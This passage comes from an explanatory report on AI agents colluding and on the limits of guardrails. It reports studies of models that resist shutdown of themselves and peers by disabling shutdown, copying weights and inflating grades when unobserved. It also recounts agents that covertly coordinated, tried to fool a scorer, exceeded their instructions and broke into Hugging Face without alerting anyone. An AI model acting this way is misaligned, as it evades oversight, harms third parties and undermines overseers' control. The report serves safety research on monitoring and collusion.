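In all of these experiments, coordinating helped each agent do the job it had been given. A profit-maximising agent that keeps prices high is doing what its owner asked, at the customers' expense, whereas a guardrail that colludes works against the people who deployed it. The pricing results are therefore only indirect evidence about guardrails. They mainly show that current models can find a profitable joint strategy without help.

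### Models that protect other models

A guardrail might also favour an agent without getting anything in return. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter, Crispino and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models would protect other models from shutdown. *I'm Sorry Hal, I Can't Say That* (Toback, 2026) describes a scenario in which a fictional company called OpenBrain told Gemini 3 Pro to decommission a server. Following the order would have shut down another AI.

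All eight models that Potter and colleagues list protected themselves and other models in at least some tests. The eight include GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.1 (news reports in April counted seven models). The models sometimes made deliberate errors, disabled shutdown processes or copied another model's weights, the numbers that define it, elsewhere. Dawn Song, one of the researchers, told Fortune (2026) that the prompt hadn't mentioned protecting other models.

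In the test most relevant to a guardrail, one model graded the work of a weaker model that would be shut down if its grade was too low. Fortune reports that some graders inflated the scores to prevent the shutdown. Some did so only when they thought nobody was watching.

That last detail helps rule out the innocent explanation that the models share the same mistakes. Earlier experiments showed that shared mistakes often lead models to overrate answers from similar models, but this effect wouldn't disappear when the grader thinks it is being watched.

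In peer-preservation, a grader can help a model under threat without that model doing anything or even knowing about it, so it isn't quite collusion in the sense of a joint strategy. This makes it harder to prevent in one respect. One of the remedies in Tirole's model is to make bribes harder to pass, which doesn't affect a supervisor who protects the worker without being bribed.

The researchers don't know why the models did this. A second article in Fortune (2026) lists their suggested explanations, which include patterns learned from human writing about protecting others, a general reluctance to harm other agents, and something like solidarity between AIs. The first explanation would support Bengio's concern about guardrails that learn by imitating people. If the cause is a reluctance to do harm, later training to behave well might have produced it, in which case filtering the human writing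 in the training data wouldn't remove it.

It is also unclear how well these scenarios predict behaviour in ordinary use. A company about to delete an AI is a familiar plot in fiction, so a model might treat the scenario as a story. A grader would also count as showing the behaviour whether it inflated one score in a hundred or all of them. Anyone who wants to use one model to monitor another should therefore measure how often the behaviour occurs on the actual task, with a prompt that states the real consequences for the monitored model.

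### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks. Each task requires an agent to break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. But some of them found a way to exchange messages, and together they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

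The two main accounts, both published on 26 August 2026, are OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two staff from METR, which evaluates AI models, and a researcher from the safety organisation Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They studied about 1,300 records of what agents did and wrote, and a copy of the main message board.

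According to METR, roughly 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. METR estimates that about 95% of the attacking agents were instances of one research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The rest appear to have been instances of the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's technical report dates the break-in to 11–13 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July and connected it to the attack the next day.

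The agents coordinated in detail. One agent with an apparently impossible task posted a request for help. About ten hours later, another agent with the same task and a much larger budget took over the first agent's research and began assigning work to others. It sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that traced back to it. The agents developed rules for pausing or vetoing each other's actions, and some signed their messages so that others couldn't impersonate them. They also overwrote each other's work, ignored requests to pause and announced discoveries that turned out to be wrong.

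Some agents risked their own tasks by running experiments that could crash their systems, because the results would help the group. Other agents recruited them and sometimes pressured them. The sacrifice was often smaller than it looks, because many of these agents had little to lose. One reasoned that its own chances were probably near zero already, so giving them up was rational.

### What the agents were trying to do

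Nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI had told them to solve their tasks through the specified weakness, and many of the agents noted in their reasoning that the attack went beyond this instruction. But the goal the attack served, getting a passing score, came from the test.

Many of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI says none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from those 198. The agents found a way to work out the flags without solving the tasks. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed a scorer would check how they got each flag, so they spent days looking for ways to fool the scorer. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so they could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

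Hundreds of agents therefore acted on the same mistaken belief. They had access to the same paper, and nearly all were copies of one model. The agents passed the mistake on to newcomers along with everything else, so coordination didn't correct it.

OpenAI and METR differ somewhat on the agents' motives. OpenAI describes the search for solutions as a main cause of the attack, while METR thinks most agents wanted to learn how the scorer worked. METR used AI to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The AI labeled 97 as interested in the scorer, 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' records, and 21 as wanting to help other agents. METR didn't have time to check these labels carefully.

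### Hundreds of agents and no alarm

Of the 533 agents already active on the board when the attack began, more than 90% joined it, even though Drexler expects large numbers of agents to help disrupt collusion. METR's search found three to six agents that considered alerting a person, but none did. One thought that reporting exposed passwords wasn't its task, and others saw no way to contact anyone.

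OpenAI quotes some agents that called the attack unethical and declined to take part. In another case, an agent proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, then dropped the idea after a second agent vetoed it as manipulative. But when an agent hesitated to run unauthorised code, another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as permission.

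The incident isn't a fair test of Drexler's proposal, because he recommends different systems with opposed tasks and few channels between them. These agents were mostly copies with similar tasks and a shared message board, and none had the job of finding fault with the others. The plan didn't need everyone's consent, so an agent that objected could leave but not stop it. The incident does show that having many agents provides little protection by itself when the other conditions favour collusion.

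The attack also doesn't show whether a monitor would have sided with the agents, because OpenAI wasn't using AI to monitor the models' reasoning in these tests, as it normally does for many of its models. It had also left out other safeguards it applies to its products. In a later experiment, OpenAI found that models could be over 100 times less likely to compromise its systems when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. So the scale of the attack is weak evidence of how often such behaviour would occur in ordinary use.

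### An investigation that relied on AI

The broad facts are well established. The messages exist, METR could trace most of them to particular agents, and OpenAI and METR describe the attack in similar terms. The agents' motives are less certain, because the evidence for them is mostly the agents' written reasoning, which isn't always a reliable account of why a model acts.

There was also far too much material for three people to read, so METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, to analyse it. METR found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was studying. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project under a harmless-looking description, and the analysis didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When METR asked a second AI analyst to review the case, it suggested that the first might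 have made the behaviour sound too serious, since other agents had approved it.

METR didn't catch its AI analysts lying, but says it might not have noticed if they had lied. The analysts' leniency could be peer-preservation or the ordinary tendency of similar models to make similar judgments. A company that uses one copy of a model to monitor another would have the same difficulty telling these explanations apart.

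### Why did the agents work together?

OpenAI trains some agents to work in teams, and it believes the unauthorised communication began when they carried this habit over to tasks they were supposed to do alone. Serious cases became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model in the attack. This fits OpenAI's explanation, but it could also have happened because agents earned higher rewards when they got help with cheating. METR's investigation didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training.

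Bengio gives a more general explanation in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, from September 2026. As in his earlier work, he traces the models' goals to imitating human writing and to training with rewards. After training, a model behaves as if it were still pursuing those rewards. When the goals of several such agents overlap, it is rational for them to communicate and work together. Bengio presents these ideas as hypotheses, and says that words such as "seek" are shorthand for a mechanism and don't imply human-like intent.

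The incident fits this explanation because nearly all the agents were the same model, and those with impossible tasks could all benefit from one general method of cheating. But agents that were stuck also searched for longer and had more chances to find the message board. The fact that most of the discussion was about unsolved tasks therefore doesn't show whether overlapping goals or persistence mattered more.

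Overlapping goals also don't easily explain why some agents helped others when doing so left them worse off. Training in teamwork or imitation of people who make sacrifices for a group might explain it. Researchers could compare these explanations by training otherwise similar models with and without teamwork, then giving some groups of agents a shared way to succeed and other groups unrelated tasks. If Bengio is right about overlapping goals, the groups with unrelated tasks should cooperate much less, whatever their training.

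The behaviour also appeared outside this attack. OpenAI found the first message of this kind in a training run on 12 May, and METR refers to reports of similar message boards among other companies' agents. This makes it less likely that the behaviour was a one-off accident, but it doesn't show what caused it.

### No guardrail without goals

All of these results come from systems that learned to pursue rewards or were told to pursue an objective. The Q-learning programs and the pricing agents maximised profit, and the agents in the Hugging Face attack were trying to pass a test. Nobody had assigned peer-preservation as a goal, but it also appeared in models trained to complete tasks and please people. The evidence is therefore a reason to worry about using such models as guardrails, but it doesn't show that a guardrail without goals would behave better.

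None of the experiments and incidents described here included a non-agentic monitor. Bengio proposed one again in a 2026 talk, *Avoiding Uncontrolled Agency with the Scientist AI*, but LawZero had listed no test of one by late November. Researchers could adapt the peer-preservation experiment into a simple test by asking a Predictor to judge the same piece of work twice, once with a note that a low score will shut down the model that wrote it and once without. The note doesn't affect the quality of the work, so the two scores should be the same.

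## Does making each system safe make the group safe?

One agent at the company maintains suppliers' phone numbers, and another maintains their bank details. Whenever a supplier's account number changes, an employee calls the phone number in the records to confirm it. The company receives one letter requesting a change to a supplier's phone number and another requesting a change to the same supplier's account number. Either change alone is harmless, because a wrong phone number moves no money and the call would expose a wrong account number. But if both changes go through, the call may reach a forger, and the company has a 50% chance of losing its next payment.

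Each agent has an honest guardrail with a 5% risk threshold. The guardrail for the phone number estimates a 2% chance that the other change will happen, so it calculates the risk as 0.02 × 0.5 = 1% and allows the action. The guardrail for the account number does the same. If each guardrail used the actual 90% chance that one change follows the other, it would calculate the risk as 0.9 × 0.5 = 45% and block the action.

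The 2% figure may be right for changes that have nothing to do with each other. It is badly wrong if one forger sent both letters, or if the agents are working together. So each estimate of harm contains a hidden estimate of how likely the two actions are to be coordinated. If a guardrail gives coordination a probability of $c$, it puts the risk at

$$0.5 \times [\,0.02\,(1-c) + 0.9\,c\,]$$

and blocks only if $c$ is at least 9%. The product rule from Bengio and colleagues' 2024 paper, which picks out one alarming but plausible hypothesis, would block once $c$ is above about 2%.

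The problem is easier if the actions happen one after the other. If the phone number changed yesterday and the Scaffold tells the second guardrail, that guardrail doesn't need to forecast the change. It puts the risk at 50% and blocks the action. *OpenAgentFlow* (2026) proposes such a system, which records the agents' actions outside the agents themselves and applies shared rules before an action takes effect. The paper points out that harm can occur even if no agent is malicious and no single prompt contains the whole risk.

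When the actions happen at the same time, the guardrails have to predict each other, and more information can make the outcome worse. Suppose each guardrail learns that the other blocks 95% of such changes. The chance that the other change goes through is then 0.9 × 0.05 = 4.5%, which puts the risk at about 2%. Both changes go through because each guardrail predicts that the other will block.

### A thousand small risks

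Suppose a thousand companies each have an agent about to take one action. Each action has an independent 0.1% chance of shutting down the payment network that all the companies use. Every guardrail allows its agent's action, since 0.1% is far below the threshold. The chance of at least one shutdown is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

To keep the total risk at 1%, each action could carry a risk of only about 0.001%. A guardrail might not be accurate enough to distinguish that from 0.1%. When one agent takes many risky actions, its guardrail can at least keep a running total. Here each guardrail checks only one action, so each could stay within a strict limit while the total risk kept growing. Großmann (2026) argues in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* that the same is true of AI in general, since even a tiny failure rate produces many failures when people use a system millions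 of times.

If the thousand risks all depend on one shared flaw, the chance of any failure drops to 0.1%, but if one action fails, all thousand do. The expected number of failures is one whether the risks are shared or independent. A shared flaw is better if one failure does as much damage as a thousand, and worse if society could recover from one failure but not from a thousand.

These guardrails can all be honest and well calibrated. The outcome depends on what people ask a guardrail and what they tell it about the other agents. The same Predictor gives a probability of 0.1% when asked whether this action will shut down the network, and 63% when asked whether the network will shut down if every company in this position does the same.

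### What the formal results prove

Hammond and colleagues note that models which evaluators judged safe separately can overcome their safeguards when combined, whether somebody intends this or not. Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves a simple version. In Spera's model, agents have capabilities, and rules say which capabilities lead to others. The supplier records need one rule:

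$$\{\text{change phone number},\ \text{change account number}\} \rightarrow \{\text{divert a payment}\}$$

An agent with only one of the capabilities on the left cannot divert a payment, but the two agents together can. This failure requires a rule with at least two conditions. If every rule had only one, combining safe agents would always be safe, because any route to a forbidden capability would start from something a single agent could already do, and that agent would have been unsafe by itself.

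Spera concedes that the mathematics isn't new, and that security researchers have studied for decades how people gain access by combining permissions. Spera also examines how common such rules are. In 900 records of AI systems using several tools, 42.6% included a step that needed more than one earlier result. Such steps are common in ordinary work and not necessarily dangerous. A computer can quickly work out what a group of agents could do if it has a complete list of rules, but nobody has such a list for the real world. Even a thousand possible actions make about 500,000 pairs and 166 million triples.

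The theorem shows that safe parts can make an unsafe whole, not that they always do. Engineers have long combined guarantees by checking that each part meets the conditions the next part's guarantee depends on. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to the layers of protection around an AI agent. If the first layer works 99% of the time, and each of the next two works 99% of the time when the layers before it have worked, all three work about 97% of the time.

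In the supplier case, the first guardrail's approval is safe only if an account change is unlikely to follow, and nobody has guaranteed that. The second guardrail would meet this condition if it always blocked account changes for a month after a phone number changed. Bensalem and colleagues count extending their approach to several agents among the most important work left to do on it.

### Teams of well-behaved agents

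Experiments with language models give a mixed answer. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared Claude Opus 4.1 working alone with teams made up of the same model. In ten of the twelve tasks, a team of consultants wrote a business plan for a client, in situations based on conduct that US regulators had alleged was unlawful. In the other two, a team wrote software, including a program that decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. Treating a patient cost eight times as much as sending them home.

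The teams did better than single agents on business goals but worse on ethics. For the business plans, ethics meant following the constitution that Anthropic publishes for Claude. On a seven-point scale, single agents' plans scored 2.9 points higher on ethics than the teams' plans. The difference was still 2.3 points when the researchers left out cases where the model refused to write the plan. People who rated 74 of the plans without knowing their source also found the teams' plans less ethical.

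The agents didn't have to conspire for this to happen. Once a manager divided the work, agents with narrow jobs such as financial projections stopped considering ethics. Other agents ignored colleagues who raised concerns, then left them off later emails. Reviewers often approved work without checking it properly. A guardrail that judged each small job separately would have detected as little of the problem as the agent doing that job. The agents that objected also lacked the power to stop the plan, which the AI critics Drexler proposes would need.

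Better models sometimes closed the gap. With Claude Opus 4.5, the difference in ethics scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.48 to 0.05 for the business plans and from 0.15 to 0.01 for the sepsis program. But it stayed at 0.14 for a program that recommended news articles. Shen and colleagues found no consistent gap in two GPT models, although one scored low on ethics even when working alone and the other had trouble working in a team. Their conclusion that alignment doesn't carry over to groups "by default" fits these results better than a claim that it never does.

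Agents can also answer differently in a group than they do alone. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026), agents that gave the expected answer when questioned alone switched to the opposite answer under pressure from a majority. A few stubborn agents could sometimes start the shift, which lasted after the researchers removed those agents. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) reports that the order in which agents contribute can change the group's decision, and that early judgments spread whether or not they are right.

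Großmann reviews several such experiments and admits that none shows the agents were perfectly aligned to begin with. The experiments are therefore evidence only that agents who pass individual tests can still form an unsafe group. The supplier case and Spera's proof better support the stronger claim that truly safe agents can form one too.

Making each system safe isn't enough to make the group safe, and it may not always be necessary. *Artificial Organisations* (2026) argues that unreliable agents can form a reliable group if they have separate duties and check each other's work, as people do in institutions that don't assume everyone is trustworthy.

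### Auditing one seller's regret

Economists who study pricing programs have come closest to a test that could rule out collusion by examining one system. The test uses regret, which is how much more a seller would have earned by charging different prices if everyone else's actions had stayed the same.

In the market from the pricing experiments, two firms that both charge 1.92 earn about 34 each per round. Either could have earned about 41 by charging 1.65, so each has a regret of at least 7. The regret calculation holds the rival's prices fixed, so a firm can't justify a high price by saying a lower one would start a price war. When both firms charge the competitive price of 1.47, neither could have earned more by charging something else, so regret is zero.

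*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) proposes that regulators estimate each seller's regret from that seller's own data. A seller counts as non-collusive if its regret is low, meaning that it responds about as well as possible to the market it faces. Any seller can meet this standard by using known algorithms, whatever its rivals do. The regulator doesn't need to read the seller's code, which might not reveal collusion anyway. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) points out that some Q-learning programs learned to keep prices high even though their code contains no sign of an intent to collude.

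The simplest kind of regret compares a seller's profit with what the best single price would have earned. This comparison can miss collusion if a seller knows something about its customers. Suppose two sellers would charge about 0.50 and 0.55 if they competed. The second always charges 0.66. The first can recognise customers who would pay at most 0.50 for either product. It charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66. No single price would have earned the first seller more, so it has no regret by this measure. But it would have earned more by charging 0.60 whenever it charged 0.66.

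The proposed audit therefore uses calibrated regret, which lets the auditor replace each price separately:

$$\text{calibrated regret} = \max_{\sigma}\ \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[u_t(\sigma(p_t)) - u_t(p_t)\right]$$

Here $p_t$ is the price in round $t$, $u_t$ is the profit a price would have earned in that round, and σ is any rule for replacing one price with another, such as charging 0.60 instead of 0.66. Detecting regret half as large takes the audit about four times as many rounds of data.

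If every seller's calibrated regret shrinks to zero, their prices approach a correlated equilibrium, in which no seller can gain by changing only its own prices. Hartline and colleagues count this as competition. So for pricing, at least, auditors can test each system's regret separately and, if every system passes, draw a conclusion about the group.

### One seller that passes is not enough

The word *every* matters here. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when one seller installs a no-regret program and a second seller then looks for the most profitable response. The sellers' product costs nothing to make, and buyers will pay up to 1. In the simplest version, everyone buys from the cheaper seller, so competition should push the price almost to zero.

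The second seller can prevent this without any threats. Suppose it draws its price at random each round, ignoring what the first seller does, so that its price is at least $p$ with probability $1/(ep)$ for any $p$ between $1/e$ (about 0.37) and 1. If the first seller charges $p$, it makes the sale with about that probability, so on average it earns

$$p \times \frac{1}{ep} = \frac{1}{e} \approx 0.37$$

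whichever price in that range it picks. A small change to the second seller's odds makes a price just under 1 slightly better than the rest, and the program learns to charge it. The second seller then undercuts the program most of the time and also earns about 0.37. Buyers pay about 0.74 on average, roughly three quarters of what a monopolist would charge.

The general proofs guarantee only a small fraction of the monopoly price, but numerical results by Arunachaleswaran and colleagues suggest the actual figure is closer to 74%. In this case the second seller threatens nobody, both sellers profit, and neither has much reason to change its program. This contradicts the usual view among economists that collusion needs threats, and that high prices without them mean somebody has failed to maximise profit.

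The first seller would pass the audit, but the second would fail. The first seller charges almost 1, so the second could have earned almost 1 per round by always charging slightly less, which puts its regret at about 0.63. An auditor who tested only the first seller would find nothing wrong, even though customers were paying far too much.

The type of regret the audit measures also matters. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) constructs a market in which both sellers pass the simpler test, which compares a seller's profit with what the best single price would have earned, yet often charge more than the competitive price, even without private information. The audit therefore has to use calibrated regret and cover every seller.

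Sellers can also pass the audit by appearing to have higher costs than they do. In the market from the pricing experiments, each product costs 1 to make. If an auditor believed the cost was about 1.53, two firms charging 1.92 would appear to have no regret. In simulations by Hartline and colleagues, Q-learning programs that knew their true costs settled on high prices. The audit caught them when it allowed for a narrow range of possible costs but passed them when the range was wide enough. A regulator may therefore have to investigate what a product costs to make, which is much more work than running a statistical test.

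### What a single record cannot show

Some coordination can't be detected from any one system's behaviour. Suppose two bidders in an auction each bid 80 or 100 with equal probability. The higher bid averages 95 if they choose independently but only 90 if their bids always match, so the seller loses 5 on average when they match. Yet in both cases, each bidder's own record is a random series of 80s and 100s.

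Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this in *Collusion with Competitive Marginals*. When coordination changes only how bids move together from round to round, a test that uses only one bidder's history is exactly as likely to flag an honest bidder as a colluder, no matter how much data it has on that bidder.

A regret audit, which checks how much more each bidder could have earned by bidding differently, may not avoid this problem. Coordinated bidders usually could have earned more, but so could honest bidders who make mistakes. In simulations by Xu and colleagues, coordination didn't raise regret above the level already present in an honest but noisy market, so an audit lenient enough to pass honest bidders would also pass coordinated ones. They haven't proved that this holds in general.

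They also tested 20 language models in auctions, giving each model three different sets of instructions. After they removed the part of the bids that public information could explain, bids from two copies of the same model were still slightly correlated, at 0.053 on average. For different models, the correlation was practically zero. The effect is small, but it appeared without any messages or agreement, so firms that use the same model could coordinate slightly without knowing it.

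Regret audits are also hard to apply outside markets. An auditor can calculate a seller's regret because the seller is trying to make a profit, which can be measured. Nobody knows what an agent with hidden goals is trying to achieve, so the auditor has no payoff to put into the formula. The same is true of a guardrail that has accidentally acquired goals.

### A guarantee for one Predictor

The safety theorem for the Scientist AI has a similar limit. Bengio and colleagues (2026) say their guarantee applies to a single Predictor, and they leave to future work whether safety carries over when several Predictors interact.

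Part of the safety argument for one Predictor extends easily to many. If the chance that one training run produces a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a million, the chance that a thousand runs produce at least one is at most one in a thousand. This bound holds even if the Predictors tend to make the same errors.

The definition of "dangerous" is the harder part, because it covers the deployment of only one Predictor. Suppose the limit is 1, and two Predictors each raise the log-odds of the same harm by 0.9. Neither counts as dangerous, but if the increases add up, they total 1.8, enough to raise the chance of harm from 1% to almost 6%. The combined increase may also be larger than the sum, as with the supplier records, where neither change did any damage without the other.

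Someone could instead define the deployment to include every Predictor and set one limit for the whole group. If the Predictors were all copies of one network, the existing argument might still work, because the group would be one Predictor answering more questions. But the companies using it would have to share a single risk budget, and competitors might not agree to do so. If the Predictors were trained separately, extending the theorem would require a new estimate of how rare dangerous combinations are. The posterior would also have to predict what the other Predictors will do, even though its training data may predate them.

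### If no system had goals

Removing goals from every system would still eliminate many motives for collusion. A system with no stake in the outcome has no reason to avoid a price war, accept a bribe, protect another AI from shutdown or recruit others for an attack.

It would also mean that no AI was looking for harmful combinations. Two agents with a shared aim can search for a pair of changes that will pass both guardrails, then make sure one follows the other, which raises the chance from 2% to 90%. Without such agents or a human forger, the two changes would coincide only by accident, and the guardrails' estimate of 1% would be about right.

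Accidents would remain, though. A thousand small risks would still combine into a 63% risk, Predictors trained on the same data would still miss the same forgeries, and two forecasts could still make each other come true. People could also still use these systems to pursue their own goals. A shopkeeper could ask a Predictor how much profit each price would bring in the long run, and have a Scaffold always charge the most profitable one. Together, the Predictor and the Scaffold would form an agent that maximises profit, and two shopkeepers who did this could end up charging high prices, as the GPT-4 agents did in the pricing experiments.

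The proposal also puts guardrails without goals around agents that still have goals. In the example of the supplier's agent that raises its prices every month, a 1% monthly rise compounds to 43% after three years. Both guardrails may be honest, and if harm means fraud or a payment to the wrong account, they are right to approve every invoice. The same Predictor might flag the increases if the Scaffold queried it on whether a buyer who cared only about the company's interests would have accepted the price. But somebody has to think of that question, and the Predictor needs data on what other suppliers charge.

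## What would have to be watched to catch coordination between agents?

In the supplier case, each guardrail saw only one of two changes to the records, and the danger came from their combination. A monitor would have to see both changes before they took effect to catch the problem. Similarly, detecting that two sellers are keeping prices high together requires comparing them. Several proposals therefore call for checking agents as a group, but they differ in how much the monitor needs to see.

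### One record for every agent

*Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) tests a guardrail that sits between agents instead of around each one. Every action is a signed entry in a shared record, and it takes effect only if the entry passes a fixed rule. The rule can depend on which agent is acting, which tool it uses and what the record already contains, but not on what a permitted message means to the agents that read it.

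The test took place in a simulated town of ten agents. All of them ran a Grok model, because a Grok town had been the most violent in an earlier simulation. The agents had 39 tools, four of which let them commit crimes: punching, intimidation, theft and arson.

Signing every action without enforcing a rule made no clear difference to the number of crimes. When the rule refused the four crime tools, the agents attempted 124 crimes in eight runs but, by design, none succeeded. When crimes went ahead and agents could report them afterwards, the signed record proved 92% of reports, compared with 42% when proof depended on witnesses. Over five runs of each kind, there were 118 crimes with the signed record and 154 with witnesses. But one agent, whose profile told it to create conflict, committed 86% of these crimes. Punished agents typically committed their next crime within about an hour of game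 time.

Even when proof was certain, the agent still gained influence on average by committing crimes. By the researchers' rough estimate, an act of intimidation gained it 80 points of influence and a proven report lost it 210. Other agents reported only a third of crimes, so the expected loss was about 69 points. They would have had to report more than 38% for crime to lose the agent influence on average, and even that might not have stopped an agent that treated being reported as more conflict.

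These experiments tested single harmful acts, not collusion. Hyland-Wood and colleagues, who designed the system they tested, note that agents could have agreed to act against a third agent using only permitted tools, but they didn't measure whether any did.

A shared record could still catch combinations listed in advance. In some runs, the rule allowed a fixed number of each crime across the whole town, and the agents never exceeded that number. A similar rule could refuse any change to a supplier's account number within a month of a change to its phone number, whichever agents made the changes. Such a rule wouldn't catch a combination nobody had thought of. In one run with a quota, the agents used up the quota for intimidation and moved on to punching.

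### Forms instead of free conversation

Restricting what agents can send each other takes less effort. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, recommends structured hand-offs, in which agents exchange information in a fixed format. The supplier's agent might be able to send only an invoice number, an amount, a due date and an account number. Ordinary software can check and log each field, and the agents have no field in which to discuss a plan.

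Restricting agents to structured forms only works if they have no other channel. The agents that attacked Hugging Face weren't supposed to communicate at all. The two sides can also read the same field differently. If one company's "deadline" is the day a payment leaves and the other's is the day it arrives, they can misunderstand each other even when the form is valid.

Forms also can't prevent collusion through the prices themselves, because an invoice has to contain a price. Reid and colleagues cite a study by Assad and colleagues of German petrol stations, where margins in markets with two or three competitors rose by roughly 36% after the stations adopted pricing algorithms, even though the algorithms had no way to exchange messages.

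Companies currently lose little by using structured hand-offs. Reid and colleagues talked to companies in mid-2026 and found that agents dealing with the public usually have narrow jobs, and that often only one is active at a time. Companies will lose more if they want their agents to negotiate, since a form also excludes any useful proposal that its designers didn't anticipate.

### Asking about many actions at once

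A Predictor could in principle catch combinations that nobody has listed. Suppose the Scaffold holds all of the company's proposed actions until the evening and then sends them to the Predictor with the question, "If all of these go ahead, will a payment reach the wrong account?" The Predictor's input would include both changes to the supplier's records. Reid and colleagues suggest a similar waiting period for deals between agents, to give people time to step in.

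The Predictor would need to see the letters behind the requests as well as the requests. Two letters about the same supplier on the same day are evidence of a single forger, and a list of actions alone would not include that evidence.

A bigger problem is that training examples would be rare. Suppose a company changes a supplier's phone number once every 1,000 days, and its account number equally often. If the changes are independent, both fall on the same day once in a million days, or about every 2,700 years. Records from 10,000 companies would contain one such coincidence every 100 days on average. So either many companies would have to pool their records, or the Predictor would have to infer the danger from what it has learned about fraud, without examples of this combination.

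The amount of computation depends on which queries the Scaffold runs. With 1,000 actions, one query about the whole list shows whether there is a problem, so the Scaffold doesn't need to check each of the roughly 500,000 pairs. If a single pair is responsible, the Scaffold can query the first 500 actions, then the first 250 or 750 depending on the result, and so on. About ten queries find the point in the list where the harm becomes likely, and the action at that point is one of the pair. Ten more find the other in the same way.

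If the compute needed for a question is proportional to the number of actions in it, the whole search takes at most about 21 times as much compute as checking every action separately. This assumes that the actions are held until the evening. If the Scaffold had to decide on each action as it arrived, and reprocess all the earlier ones each time, it would need about 500 times as much compute as separate checks, unless it could reuse its earlier work. These are rough estimates for a Predictor that nobody has finished building, and they assume that it can process a long list reliably. The search also fails when the danger comes from a thousand small risks, because no single pair of actions is responsible, and somebody then has to decide whose actions to stop.

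### When the agents have different owners

All of this is fairly simple if one company runs every agent. If the agents belong to different companies, each company can see its own agents' instructions and logs but not the others', and nobody sees the whole. Reid and colleagues distinguish three situations by how much common governance the agents share:

| | Who can act | Duties they can hold | What they can't see |
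| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One owner | The owner | Setting permissions, keeping logs and checking the system as a whole | Outcomes that no single agent's design predicts |
| Several owners with shared rules | Each owner, for its own agents | Limiting what its agents can do; having a person approve large or irreversible deals | How the other owners built and instructed their agents |
| | The platform or agreement that connects them | Defining common terms, identifying agents, joining logs, monitoring the whole group and pausing it | Whatever the owners don't report and the agents do elsewhere |
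| The open internet | Each owner, and voluntary standards bodies | Treating unknown agents as untrusted; building shared identity and reputation systems | Who is behind an unknown agent and what it is for |

In the second situation, the company and its supplier could each sign the log of its own agent's actions, and the platform could join the logs. Reid and colleagues point out that a signature only commits the signer to an account of an action and doesn't prove that the action happened.

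Owners also have little reason to look for collusion that benefits them at their customers' expense. Reid and colleagues therefore argue that the shared rules should require every owner to monitor its agents and share the results. The platform may have little reason to look either. In the market from the pricing experiments, each firm's revenue is about 69 per round at the competitive price and 70 at the single-owner price, so a platform that took a percentage of sales would earn almost the same at both prices.

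A platform could look for prices that move together, but prices also move together when costs change. Suppose that sellers collude in 10 of 1,000 markets, and that a monitor detects nine of those but also flags 5% of the honest markets. It would flag about 59 markets, and sellers would be colluding in only nine of them, or 15%. Reid and colleagues describe a marketplace that automatically suspends the agents involved, but with numbers like these, a flag would be a better reason to investigate than to suspend anyone.

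The party that keeps the record could also cheat. In their last experiment, Hyland-Wood and colleagues divided the ten agents among three organisations and let one of them host the record. While the host was honest, there were no crimes. They then programmed the host to let its own agents' crimes through, delete the evidence and make false accusations. It let through 71 crimes, rejected all 42 complaints and upheld all 55 false accusations.

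When every organisation checked the record for itself, the same cheating achieved nothing, because an action took effect only if every organisation except the one acting accepted it. The researchers say this outcome followed from the design, but the agents' behaviour under the cheating host surprised them. The honest organisations' agents filed more complaints on the second day than on the first, although none had succeeded, and nobody proposed removing an agent of the cheating organisation. The cheating organisation also never rejected its rivals' legitimate actions. It could have blocked all of them under this acceptance rule, though the others could have seen that it was breaking the rule.

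Another disadvantage of a record that every party holds is that it can show competitors each other's prices. The pricing agents that Bichler and colleagues studied competed harder when they couldn't see their rival's prices. Cryptography may help, since Reid and colleagues mention methods that let an agent prove it has enough money for a purchase without revealing its balance.

### Competition law without an agreement

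Where no platform has authority over all the sellers, the state may have to act. In the United States, the main ban on collusion applies to a contract, combination or conspiracy. The European Union's ban also covers "concerted practices", in which firms knowingly coordinate without a formal agreement. Neither ban forbids a seller from noticing its rival's price and deciding, by itself, not to undercut it. Any sensible seller considers how its rivals will react, and a court could hardly order it not to.

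The GPT-4 agents in the pricing experiments kept prices high without meeting. Each agent wrote its notes alone, and neither firm's owner needed to know what the agents had learned. The notes about price wars would help a court understand why prices stayed high, but they wouldn't be evidence of a secret meeting. Customers lose as much as they would if there had been one.

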